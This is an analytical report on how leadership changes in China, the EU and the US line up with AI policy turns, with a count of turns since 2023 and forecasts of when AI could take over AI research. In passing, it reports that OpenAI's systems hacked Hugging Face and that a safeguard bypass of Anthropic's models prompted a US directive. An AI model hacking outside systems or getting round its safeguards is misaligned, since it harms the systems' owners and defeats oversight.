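The party congress fills only party posts. The following March, the National People's Congress elects the president and approves the premier, vice-premiers and ministers. Xi is likely to remain both party leader and president, but other state posts may change hands then. Ding Xuexiang, for example, is the executive vice-premier and oversees science and technology. If he is promoted or leaves, China will have a new senior official for AI, formally appointed in March 2028.

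By late 2026 almost nobody who studies Chinese politics expected Xi to leave in 2027. Wu calls it unrealistic to think that Xi won't seek a fourth term. The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (2026), published after the October plenum, also reports that he is widely expected to seek one. The sinologist Xulio Ríos says in El Espectador's *Las sillas vacías en China* (2026) that the lack of a chosen successor makes another term more likely but not certain.

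It is unclear who will serve alongside Xi after the 2027 congress. Under an informal rule, Politburo members could stay if they were 67 or younger at a congress but had to retire if they were 68 or older. If Xi applied the rule to everyone but himself in 2027, every other member except Ding would have to leave the Standing Committee, according to Czin (2025), in *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term*. Xi applied it selectively in 2022, when he kept Zhang Youxia, a 72-year-old general, and retired Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, who at 67 were young enough to stay. Czin expects him to make a few exceptions again. Wu estimates that about 45% of the Central Committee's full members will be new.

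Purges have made the line-up harder to predict. Of the roughly 205 full members of the Central Committee chosen in 2022, only 162 attended the October plenum, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore told the Straits Times that about a fifth of the full members have been expelled, which he called unprecedented since China's economic reforms began. Only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin remain active on the seven-member Central Military Commission.

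The purges are ambiguous evidence about Xi's own position. In August 2025 Czin argued that Xi could discard officials he had promoted from obscurity without looking weak, and that losses among his oldest associates would be a better sign of trouble. Czin counted Zhang Youxia among those associates, since his father and Xi's had served together in the civil war. Zhang is now one of the commission's missing members, which should count as a warning by Czin's test. Yet according to El Espectador, Czin and his Brookings colleague Allie Matthias saw the October plenum as preparation for a fourth term, and worried that Xi would become more isolated. The test may be a poor one, or outsiders may know too little about Zhang's fall to apply it.

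Czin thinks the defining question in 2027 is whether Xi names an heir. In his view, the heir would be a civilian born in the 1960s or later who sits on the Standing Committee and becomes a vice-chairman of the military commission. No civilian other than Xi has sat on the commission since 2012. Ríos mentions Ding as a person to watch but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has chosen him. Three Asia Society analysts, also in El Espectador, write that Xi may delay because an heir would gain power he couldn't fully control, but that waiting leaves nobody prepared to take over.

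Chinese officials don't publicly compete for these posts by offering different programmes. The general secretary delivers one report to the congress, and the delegates discuss and approve it. Candidates advance through political loyalty, which an official from the party's personnel department ranked above other requirements when the delegate election began. Czin therefore expects turbulent personnel politics and fairly steady policy in a fourth term.

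The five-year plan, China's main document on economic priorities, is one reason to expect that steadiness, because it runs on a separate cycle. The Central Committee approved a proposal for the 2026–2030 plan in October 2025, and the legislature was due to approve the full plan in March 2026, according to Brookings' *Purges, personnel, and policy* (2025). *China's Fourth Plenum 2025* (Chen and Shi, 2026) reports that the proposal stresses technological self-reliance. It also notes that the party usually takes up the plan at its fifth plenum and party governance at its fourth. This time the party swapped the two topics, so the plan stayed on schedule.

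A Politburo that takes over in late 2027 thus inherits a plan with three years left, and gets its first chance to write its own in autumn 2030. The leaders chosen at the 2032 congress would then inherit that plan, again with more than three years left.

Personnel changes can still alter AI policy, mostly by changing how officials carry it out. Shengyu Wang of the Asia Society told the Straits Times that local officials must show absolute loyalty, meet ambitious technology targets and keep to tight budgets all at once, so any misstep in an experiment can ruin them. New leaders could make officials more or less afraid to experiment. Czin also argues that Xi gives real authority to people he trusts, and that Premier Li Qiang has more say over economic policy than his predecessor had. A trusted new premier or vice-premier could therefore affect AI policy even if the written plan stays the same.

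Czin forecasts continuity, with one exception. If Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, wins a fourth consecutive presidential term in January 2028, he thinks an ageing Xi may turn to more coercive measures, such as seizing outlying islands, though a full invasion is unlikely. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so its election could affect AI development more than the Chinese Communist Party congress a few months earlier.

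The nomination stage in China is nearly useless as a branch point because outsiders see little of it, and the congress vote is a formality. The first plenum is much better, because the order in which the new Standing Committee walks on stage is public and unambiguous. A writer could put an heir on the military commission in one branch and not in the other. This split is worth including in a timeline that runs into the 2030s, when Xi will be nearly 80 and a succession could depend on whether there is an heir. In a timeline that ends in 2029, the congress should probably be a milestone in every branch. Waiting until March 2028 to branch makes sense only if the story depends on who runs the science ministries.

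### European Union: a new Commission, and national votes that change the Council

The European Commission, the EU's executive and the only body that can propose most EU laws, takes months to form after a European Parliament election. In 2024 polls closed on 9 June. National leaders nominated Ursula von der Leyen for a second term as Commission president on 27 June, and Parliament elected her on 18 July. On 17 September she presented her team, drawn from one nominee per country. Parliamentary committees questioned the nominees in early November, and Parliament approved the whole team on 27 November. The new Commission took office on 1 December, 175 days after the polls closed.

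In 2019 it took 189 days from the European Parliament election for a new Commission to take office, partly because Parliament rejected three nominees. In both 2019 and 2024, the outgoing Commission stayed on for an extra month. A scenario should therefore have the next Commission take office around 1 December 2029, even though the current term ends on 31 October.

After the Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the Council have to agree on it. The Council consists of ministers from the 27 national governments, so any national election can change its membership. Most laws need the support of 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population, and at least four countries with more than 35% can block one. France has about 15% and Germany almost 19%, so if both oppose a law, they need only two other countries of modest size to block it.

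France votes first, on 18 April 2027, with a runoff on 2 May. The government confirmed these dates on 25 November 2026, according to SocialMag's *Présidentielle 2027 : premier tour le 18 avril, second tour le 2 mai* (2026). The constitution requires the first round to take place 20 to 35 days before the president's term expires in mid-May, according to Xinhua's *French presidential election set for April 18, May 2 next year* (2026), and the only Sundays in that window are 11 and 18 April. Gérard Larcher, the president of the French Senate, had asked for the earlier date to keep the runoff away from the May Day marches.

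Emmanuel Macron can't run for a third term in a row, so France will have a new president. The president represents France among the national leaders, but the ministers who vote in the Council belong to the prime minister's government, which the National Assembly can bring down. A new president without a majority in the Assembly can dissolve it, and an election must then be held within 40 days. France's votes on EU law might not change until the summer of 2027, or might not change much at all if the Assembly remains hostile.

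The new French president's term runs until 2032, so he or she will take part when national leaders nominate the next Commission president in 2029. Germany's new government will also be represented.

The AI Act's bans of December 2026, its August 2027 deadline for older models and its high-risk rules of December 2027 and August 2028 all arrive under the present Commission and Parliament. Only national elections can change who decides about them, and only partly. Even a French government set on another delay would need the Commission to propose it and other countries to vote for it.

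The European Commission must submit a review of the whole AI Act to Parliament and the Council by 2 August 2029, a few weeks after the Parliament election. The outgoing Commission will write the review, and the next one will decide what to do with it. The next Commission will also be in office in August 2030, when public authorities must bring the high-risk systems they already use into compliance.

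The Parliament's July vote on the Commission president is a better branch point than the Parliament election or December, when the Commission takes office. The election rarely has one clear winner, so a writer would have to guess at the coalition, and by December the Commission's priorities are already public. To win the July vote, the candidate has to bargain with the party groups and publish political guidelines. Von der Leyen's July 2019 guidelines promised legislation on AI, and her July 2024 guidelines promised to open European supercomputers to AI start-ups. Either document was a better guide to the next five years of AI policy than that year's seat counts.

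A scenario should branch at the French presidential runoff of 2 May 2027 if its writer believes the finalists would treat the AI Act differently. Waiting for the National Assembly vote would be more accurate, but it would add a branch for an effect that is already indirect.

### How long policy takes to follow a date

The three systems differ in how long new leaders wait for office, and also in what they can do quickly once they have it.

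| System | From vote or congress to office | A quick change | A slow change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 74 days | Revoking an executive order: the first day | Trump's AI action plan: ordered on 23 January 2025, published on 23 July |
| China | About a day for party posts, about five months for state posts | New policy from a sitting leader: any time | A national data agency: five months from the 2022 congress to its announcement, a year to its opening |
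| European Union | 175 days in 2024 | Digital Omnibus: eight months from proposal to entry into force | AI Act: promised in July 2019, proposed in April 2021, in force in August 2024 |

The examples are single cases, and the European ones show how much the time can vary. The Omnibus moved fast because companies weren't ready for a deadline in August 2026, and legislators finished days before it. The AI Act had no such deadline and was a much larger law. The table also leaves out the time between a law's entry into force and its full application, which for the AI Act will be at least four years.

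In the United States, and to some extent in the EU, loosening rules tends to be faster than creating them, so the branches that follow an election can take effect at different speeds. Suppose one American candidate in 2028 wants to scrap the federal government's AI rules and the other wants to license large training runs. If the first wins, AI companies could face different conditions in the last week of January 2029. If the second wins, a quick timeline would have Congress passing a law in early 2030 and an agency finishing its rules in 2031, after the next midterm. The companies would spend the first two years under much the same rules as before, though they might already be lobbying, moving training abroad or rushing to finish large runs before licensing begins.

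A scenario in which both winners have a new AI regime on 20 January 2029 would therefore make the second branch look much more effective than it could be. The same goes for Europe. A Commission that takes office in December 2029 would have a replacement for the AI Act in force in the summer of 2034 if it took as long as the 2019 Commission did with the original.

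## How many turns in AI policy since 2023 fell on political dates

This section uses 20 turns in AI policy since 2023, in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and China, to test whether political dates are good places to split a scenario. A turn is an official act that reverses a government's AI policy or sharply redirects it. Governments in their first six months after a scheduled transition made about three times as many turns as expected by chance, but 14 of the 20 turns came at other times.

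### Rules for the count

The count runs from 1 January 2023 to 30 November 2026. It includes only changes of course, so it leaves out some important acts. The EU's AI Act followed a 2021 proposal, and China's July 2023 rules on generative AI extended a series of rules on algorithms begun in 2021. The count also leaves out failed attempts. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* (2026), so the states kept their powers. When a government undoes or follows up its own act within a month, the two acts count as one turn.

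Each turn belongs to one of four groups:

- Scheduled transition: the turn came in the first 180 days of the government that resulted.
- Unscheduled transition: the turn came in the first 180 days under the new leader.
- Incident or new model: official statements, press reports or the turn's own content connect it with a hack, a scandal or the release of a powerful AI system.
- None: the turn fits none of the other groups.

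A turn counts as falling on a political date if it came within 180 days after a scheduled transition, even if something else probably caused it, so the count favours political dates. The same rule would be useless for AI model releases, because they are so frequent that almost every turn comes soon after one.

| Date | Government | Turn | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 June 2023 | UK | Announces a summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI, ten weeks after a white paper that favoured light rules | Incident or new model |
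| 30 October 2023 | US | Joe Biden orders developers of the largest models to report their safety tests | Incident or new model |
| 17 July 2024 | UK | New Labour government promises legislation on the most powerful models | Scheduled transition |
| 13 January 2025 | US | AI diffusion rule extends limits on chip exports to most of the world | None |
| 20 January 2025 | US | Donald Trump revokes Biden's order | Scheduled transition |
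| 11 February 2025 | EU | Commission announces that it will withdraw its AI liability directive | Scheduled transition |
| 14 February 2025 | UK | AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute and drops bias from its remit | None |
| April 2025 | US | Stops sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip | Scheduled transition |
| 13 May 2025 | US | Abandons the diffusion rule | Scheduled transition |
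| May 2025 | China | Leaves the planned AI law out of the government's yearly legislative plan | None |
| June 2025 | Canada | New AI minister puts economic benefits ahead of regulation | Unscheduled transition |
| July 2025 | US | Lets H20 sales resume | Scheduled transition |
| September 2025 | China | Tells large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market | None |
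| 19 November 2025 | EU | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, which delays the AI Act's high-risk rules | None |
| 8 December 2025 | US | Agrees to sales to China of the more powerful H200 chip | None |
| 11 December 2025 | US | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | None |
| 2 June 2026 | US | Trump asks companies for early access to their most advanced models | Incident or new model |
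| 12 June 2026 | US | Blocks foreigners' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Incident or new model |
| 29 September 2026 | US | White House accord with six companies, followed on 4 October by the Super Intelligence Force | Incident or new model |
| 16 November 2026 | US | Restricts Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres | Incident or new model |

Six turns followed a scheduled transition, one an unscheduled transition, and six an incident or a new model. Seven fit none of these.

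### The arithmetic

Four scheduled transitions took effect during the period. China's legislature filled the state posts in March 2023, Britain's Labour government took office on 5 July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen's second Commission on 1 December 2024, and Trump on 20 January 2025. American midterms don't count because the president stays in office. Canada isn't counted because its transition was unscheduled. Mark Carney became prime minister after a resignation, then called and won an early election.

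- Days within 180 days of a scheduled transition: 4 × 180 = 720
- All days: 5 governments × 1,430 days = 7,150
- Share of days: 720 ÷ 7,150 = 10.1%
- Share of turns: 6 ÷ 20 = 30%

Windows of other lengths give a similar result.

| Window after taking office | Turns inside it | Share of turns | Share of days | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 4 | 20% | 5.0% | 4.0 |
| 180 days | 6 | 30% | 10.1% | 3.0 |
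| 365 days | 10 | 50% | 20.4% | 2.4 |

The ratio falls as the window lengthens, as it should if new governments do most of their reversing early.

Six is a small number, though, and the turns aren't independent of one another. If they were, and each was equally likely to fall on any day of its own government's period, about 2.4 of them would fall in the 180-day windows, and six or more would do so roughly once in 40 tries. But four of the six come from a single inauguration. The count therefore depends heavily on one president, who has also changed course often at other times. Here are the American turns on their own:

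| Period | Days | Turns | Average gap between turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden, from January 2023 | 750 | 2 | 375 days |
| Trump, first 180 days | 180 | 4 | 45 days |
| Trump, afterwards | 500 | 6 | 83 days |

Trump's administration made turns a little less than twice as often in its first 180 days as it did later, and even its later rate was more than four times Biden's. Part of that gap must come from the faster progress of AI, which gave Trump more to react to, and part may come from the choice of turns, since recent American events are the easiest to find. Even so, a scenario writer who applied the three-to-one ratio to every future transition would be generalising from an administration that changed course unusually often.

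The British election is a borderline case because Rishi Sunak chose the 2024 date, although the law required a vote by January 2025. If it counted as unscheduled, five of the 20 turns would fall in 7.6% of the days. If Canada's early election counted as scheduled instead, seven turns would fall in 12.6% of the days. Either way, the share of turns is about three times the share of days.

### What new governments reversed

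Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order is the clearest example of a policy turn that a scenario writer could have predicted and put on one branch of the 2024 election. The Republican platform had promised it, and the Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* notes that signals of a revocation continued during the transition because of concerns that the order stifled innovation.

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 earlier orders and memoranda, and Biden's AI order was 59th on the list. The opening section of the 2025 order gives reasons related to diversity programmes, borders and climate policy, but none related to AI. Trump set out a replacement policy three days later in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever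 stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

The Conference Board also points out that agencies had already finished much of the work Biden had ordered, including the development of safety principles. A scenario in which a new president repeals an AI order on the first afternoon should therefore separate what stops that day from what has already happened, which the president can't undo with a signature.

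Biden's officials issued the diffusion rule in the last week of his term, and companies had to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced its end. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that the responsible under secretary told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, which ended it in practice, while the department left the formal notice and a replacement for later.

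The political calendar probably explains the start of the diffusion rule as well as its end. An outgoing administration has a reason to publish what it has ready before it loses the power to do so. The rule's publication is in the "none" group only because the groups cover what happens after a transition. Counting it as a calendar turn would raise the calendar's share to seven turns in 20, but a fair comparison would then also have to include the last weeks of every outgoing government in the calendar's share of days.

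Britain's turn was also predictable. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and the government repeated this in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, 12 days after taking office. A year later it still hadn't published a bill. A scenario branch that treated the announced law as enacted would have been wrong.

The EU's turn came at a scheduled transition in which the leader didn't change. In 2022 von der Leyen's first Commission proposed the AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue. Her second Commission dropped it in its first yearly work programme, 72 days after taking office, because it saw no prospect of agreement among the governments and Parliament. The new term gave the Commission a chance to drop stalled proposals. A scenario tree that branched on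 who became Commission president would have missed the turn, even on the branch where von der Leyen stayed.

The election had even less to do with the two H20 turns. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within Biden's export limits. In April 2025 Trump's administration stopped its sales in China by requiring a licence, and in July it let them resume. The July decision came on the 176th day of the term, so both turns count as falling on political dates, although the same president made both and the second reversed the first. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had alarmed Washington in January 2025 with a model that competed with the best American ones, and that may have done more to cause the April restriction than the inauguration did.

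Only three of the six turns in the windows therefore fit the usual picture of an election changing policy, in which a different party takes power and reverses its predecessor. They are the end of Biden's order, the end of the diffusion rule and Labour's promise of a law. These three make up 15% of all the turns, still more than the 10% of days that fall in the windows.

### Reversals inside a term

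Chip policy kept changing after the windows closed. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decision to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. This very large change in formal policy may have added almost no computing power in China.

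The 2024 election put Trump in a position to make the H200 decision, but nothing on the political calendar in December 2025 explains its date. The same is true of his order against state AI laws three days later. Congress had already refused to pre-empt those laws, so he tried with the powers he had. According to Excélsior, the order created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws and made an exception for child protection. The president can't cancel a state law by decree, so the order's effect depends on the courts.

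Europe's main reversal within a term was the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed almost a year after taking office. It delayed rules that von der Leyen's first Commission had proposed and her officials had been preparing to enforce. The causes included companies' lack of readiness, late technical standards and a growing worry that Europe was falling behind in technology. A writer who assumed the Commission's policy would stay the same from 2024 to 2029 because its president did would have missed both of the EU's turns.

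Some of the remaining turns may follow a political date in another country. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration, and three days after it and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Canada's minister made his speech in June 2025, when the new American policy was well established. Both governments had their own reasons, but a scenario tree that covers several countries should let an American result change the odds of a turn in other countries. The count leaves out this kind of influence because it compares each government's turns only with that government's own political calendar.

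China's turns are the hardest to explain from outside. The State Council included the planned AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025, midway between two party congresses. The instruction on Nvidia chips became public through press reports. It came after Washington had allowed H20 sales again, so Chinese officials may have seen a chance to push companies towards domestic chips. Neither act coincided with a change in the top leadership.

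### Incidents and new models

All four American turns in 2026 followed an incident or a new model. The sequence began in April, when Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos, a model that could find long-overlooked software flaws, so that the partners could strengthen their defences first. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* links this ability to the concerns behind the order Trump signed on 2 June.

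Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it after an overnight campaign by critics including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Magnolia Tribune, *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, 2026). Less than two weeks later he signed a very similar text. The main change Lennett found was that companies would give the government access for up to 30 days before release, instead of the 90 days allowed in the draft.

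Whether this order was a turn is debatable. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treats it as one. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct response to the national security risks of advanced models. But taking part is voluntary, and the order cannot be read as allowing compulsory licensing. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who thought it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". The order belongs in the count because the administration had spent 2025 removing oversight of new models and now set up a process for assessing them.

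Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for general use, on 9 June. Ten days after its previous action, on 12 June, the government went much further. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't be sure of complying while the models stayed online, so it turned them off for everybody.

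In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company believed a way of bypassing the model's safeguards had prompted the directive. Anthropic said the demonstration of this bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set in statute.

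The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. In the meantime, at the government's request, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration approved. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order lasted only 18 days, but AI companies now know that the government is willing to restrict a model this way without a new law.

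For a timeline, the speed of the action matters as much as its content. The government acted three days after a product launch, while an American election winner waits 74 days before even taking office. It could act so fast because it used an existing power in an agency that already had staff. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that the attacks of September 2001 overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset Biden's plan for stable relations with Moscow. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but had no plan for the events themselves.

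The September accord is the weakest entry in the table, and a reader could reasonably say that it did not change policy. Its link to an incident is an inference from its subject and its timing, 11 weeks after OpenAI's systems hacked Hugging Face. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised internal controls that track what their systems can do, outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee that would first meet by 31 January 2027. But Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with companies instead of regulating them. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) stresses that the commitments are voluntary, and that the executive order of the same day mostly tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead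 of "artificial intelligence". Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work and keep America ahead. In November he told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any strict regulation of the technology.

The November chip rule has a clearer trigger. On 29 October newspapers reported American officials' suspicions about a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer. The company already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues date the rule on overseas data centres to 16 November, and say Megaspeed and six other companies were added to the export blacklist a week later. The midterm elections took place on 3 November, between the newspaper reports and the rule. They left a Republican administration facing a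 Democratic Congress with many members promising investigations, which gave it a second reason to look strict. The elections might therefore partly explain the rule. The windows open only when winners take office, so they miss effects like this.

### How much the choice of turns matters

Someone else would have compiled a different list. With reasonable changes to this one, the share of turns that followed a scheduled transition ranges from about 22% to 35%.

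| Change to the list | Turns after a scheduled transition |
| --- | --- |
| Leave out both H20 turns | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Count the H20 ban and its reversal as one turn | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| No change | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Add China's generative AI rules of July 2023 | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Leave out the UK summit, the UK institute's new name and the White House accord | 6 of 17 (35%) |

China's rules would count as falling on a political date because they came four months after the new state leadership took office, although they were clearly a response to ChatGPT. According to the legal notes on CustomsMobile, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI infrastructure on 23 July 2025. That was the 185th day of his term, so the revocation narrowly misses the window, by five days. It isn't in the table because Trump's replacement order also aimed to get data centres built.

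The list probably also overrepresents the United States. Twelve of the 20 turns are American, and China's government often changes policy through unpublished instructions. The period includes only one American presidential transition and no Chinese party congress, the two kinds of date that matter most for the next few years.

Even with a bigger sample, a count of dates would measure when governments act, not why. Suppose a president makes eight policy turns at regular intervals over a four-year term, and the losing candidate would have made none of them. The election decided all eight, but only one falls in the first 180 days, about as many as chance would give.

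Some real turns that didn't fall on political dates may still have depended on who was president. Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025, almost 11 months after his inauguration, and a Democratic president might well never have signed it. The June 2026 order made up for some of the federal oversight that Trump had removed on his first day, so a president who had kept Biden's order might not have needed it. The Fable 5 directive is less clear. Any president that June would have faced a model with the same abilities, and the Commerce Department would have had the same legal powers, but under Biden's reporting rules officials might have known more about the model before its release.

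## Whether a political date falls before, during or after the decisive period

An election winner can change only the choices that are still open when they take office. If AI systems take over AI research by the end of 2027 and governments can no longer steer what follows, the November 2028 election comes too late to be a branch point, however much the candidates differ. If AI is still decades from that point, the 2028 winner matters mainly through laws and agencies that later governments could abolish. A scenario writer therefore needs to know how likely the decisive period is to fall in each term of office. Forecasters rarely date the decisive period, but they do date AI milestones that might mark its end.

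### Laying a forecast over the terms of office

A forecast of when AI will reach some milestone can be drawn as a probability curve over future dates. The area under the curve between two successive inaugurations is the chance that the milestone arrives in that term.

The forecasts in this example are illustrative. Each is a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This suits waiting times because they can't be negative but can run much longer than expected. Two numbers define it, the median wait and the spread. A spread of 0.8 in log years puts about two thirds of the probability between the median divided by 2.2 and the median multiplied by 2.2. For a median of two years, that range is 11 months to almost four and a half years.

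The chance that the milestone arrives within t years is Φ(ln(t ÷ median) ÷ 0.8). Here ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point (NORM.S.DIST in a spreadsheet). Counting from 1 December 2026, the next inauguration is 2.14 years away and the one after that is 6.14 years away. With a median of two years:

- Before 20 January 2029: ln(2.14 ÷ 2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.08, and Φ(0.08) = 53%
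- Before 20 January 2033: ln(6.14 ÷ 2) ÷ 0.8 = 1.40, and Φ(1.40) = 92%
- In the next presidential term: 92% − 53% = 39%
- Later: 100% − 92% = 8%

The same sums for longer medians give very different results.

| Median wait (illustrative) | Before 20 January 2029 | In the 2029–2033 term | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| 6 years | 10% | 41% | 49% |
| 24 years | 0.1% | 4% | 96% |

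The next presidential term has about a 40% chance of containing the decisive period whether the median forecast is two years away or six. Two forecasters whose medians differ by four years can therefore agree on the probability for the next president's term and still disagree sharply about the current one's.

A writer whose story reaches January 2029 with the choices still open has already ruled out the first column. Someone with the two-year median should then give the next term 39 of the remaining 47 points, or 83%, and someone with the six-year median should give it 46%. An election can therefore be a very important branch point in the slower versions of a timeline and almost irrelevant in the faster ones.

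The spread mostly affects the later terms. With a two-year median, raising the spread from 0.8 to 1.2 leaves the present term's share at 52% but increases the share after January 2033 from 8% to 18%.

A policy may also take effect long after a new government takes office. In the earlier example of a licensing law, the agency finished its rules in 2031, about two years into the term. With the two-year median, the milestone has only a 10% chance of falling between January 2031 and January 2033, compared with 39% for the whole term. With the six-year median, the chances are 19% and 41%. A law that survives the next election would also cover milestones after 2033. An executive order can take effect on the first afternoon of the term, so an election can come early enough for an executive order to apply but too late for a law that requires new rules.

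The method works for any political calendar. The two-year forecast puts about 75% of the probability in the five years after China's 2027 party congress, and about 69% before the next European Commission takes office in December 2029. So the leaders the Chinese party picks next year are much more likely to be in office during the decisive period than the Commission that follows the 2029 European elections.

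### Which event each forecast dates

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from November, is the AI Futures Project's newest forecast and gives the earliest dates of those compared here. All the team's forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters give top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which can automate all white-collar work, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The forecast for the AI researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

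The main reason for the change was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The team translates this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the team's model, Kokotajlo's.

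The team then extrapolated from the new evidence in several ways, which gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Even the latest date is about half a year before the inauguration. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods start from a few measurements of one company, some of which are its employees' estimates of their own productivity. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3. It also couldn't publish some of the underlying data, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*.

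Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, covers different events. On 26 October its median date was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI. Its quartiles for general AI put a quarter of the probability before 26 March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036. If the probability is spread evenly between each pair of published dates, about 8 of the 25 percentage points between the lower quartile and the median fall before the next inauguration, which comes 300 days into that 957-day interval. This gives roughly 33% for the present term, 26% for the next term and 41% for later years.

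The same calculation gives a 66% chance that weakly general AI arrives before the inauguration. The forecast's lower quartile, 23 September 2026, had already passed when Metaculus showed it. Some forecasters may think that an existing system qualifies, and others may not have updated their predictions, so the early part of the forecast is not very reliable.

Neither question is about AI taking over AI research. According to Longterm Wiki, the general AI question requires one system to pass a Turing test (convincing people in conversation that it is human), show robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. An AI system could plausibly run a research laboratory without being able to control a robot, in which case the decisive period might end before Metaculus's date. The date could also come before the decisive period, since a system that passes every test may still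 be unable to replace human workers.

Two smaller Metaculus questions are more relevant to which presidential term is decisive. The first is how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence. The median answer is 28 months, and adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, a year into the next term. Adding medians is only a rough guide, and the quartiles for this question run from 8 months to almost 10 years. The second is when, if ever, somebody will launch a project towards general AI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo projects. The median answer is February 2028, in the last year of the present term, though only 91 people have answered. This question is useful because it dates a decision a government might make rather than an AI capability.

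The following table lays these forecasts over the presidential terms.

| Forecast | Event | Before 20 January 2029 | In the 2029–2033 term | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | More than 50% | No figure | No figure |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | At least 35–65% | No figure | No figure |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI | About 66% | At least 9% | At most 25% |
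| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI | About 33% | About 26% | About 41% |

The Metaculus figures are interpolations, and the rows cover different questions. Someone could consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and general AI in 2030.

### The present term, the next term or no single term

On the AI Futures Project's forecast, the decisive period probably falls within the current term. An estimate from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives this view some support. HeadTopics reports that he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continues at its current pace. In the American defence press, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts say superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027.

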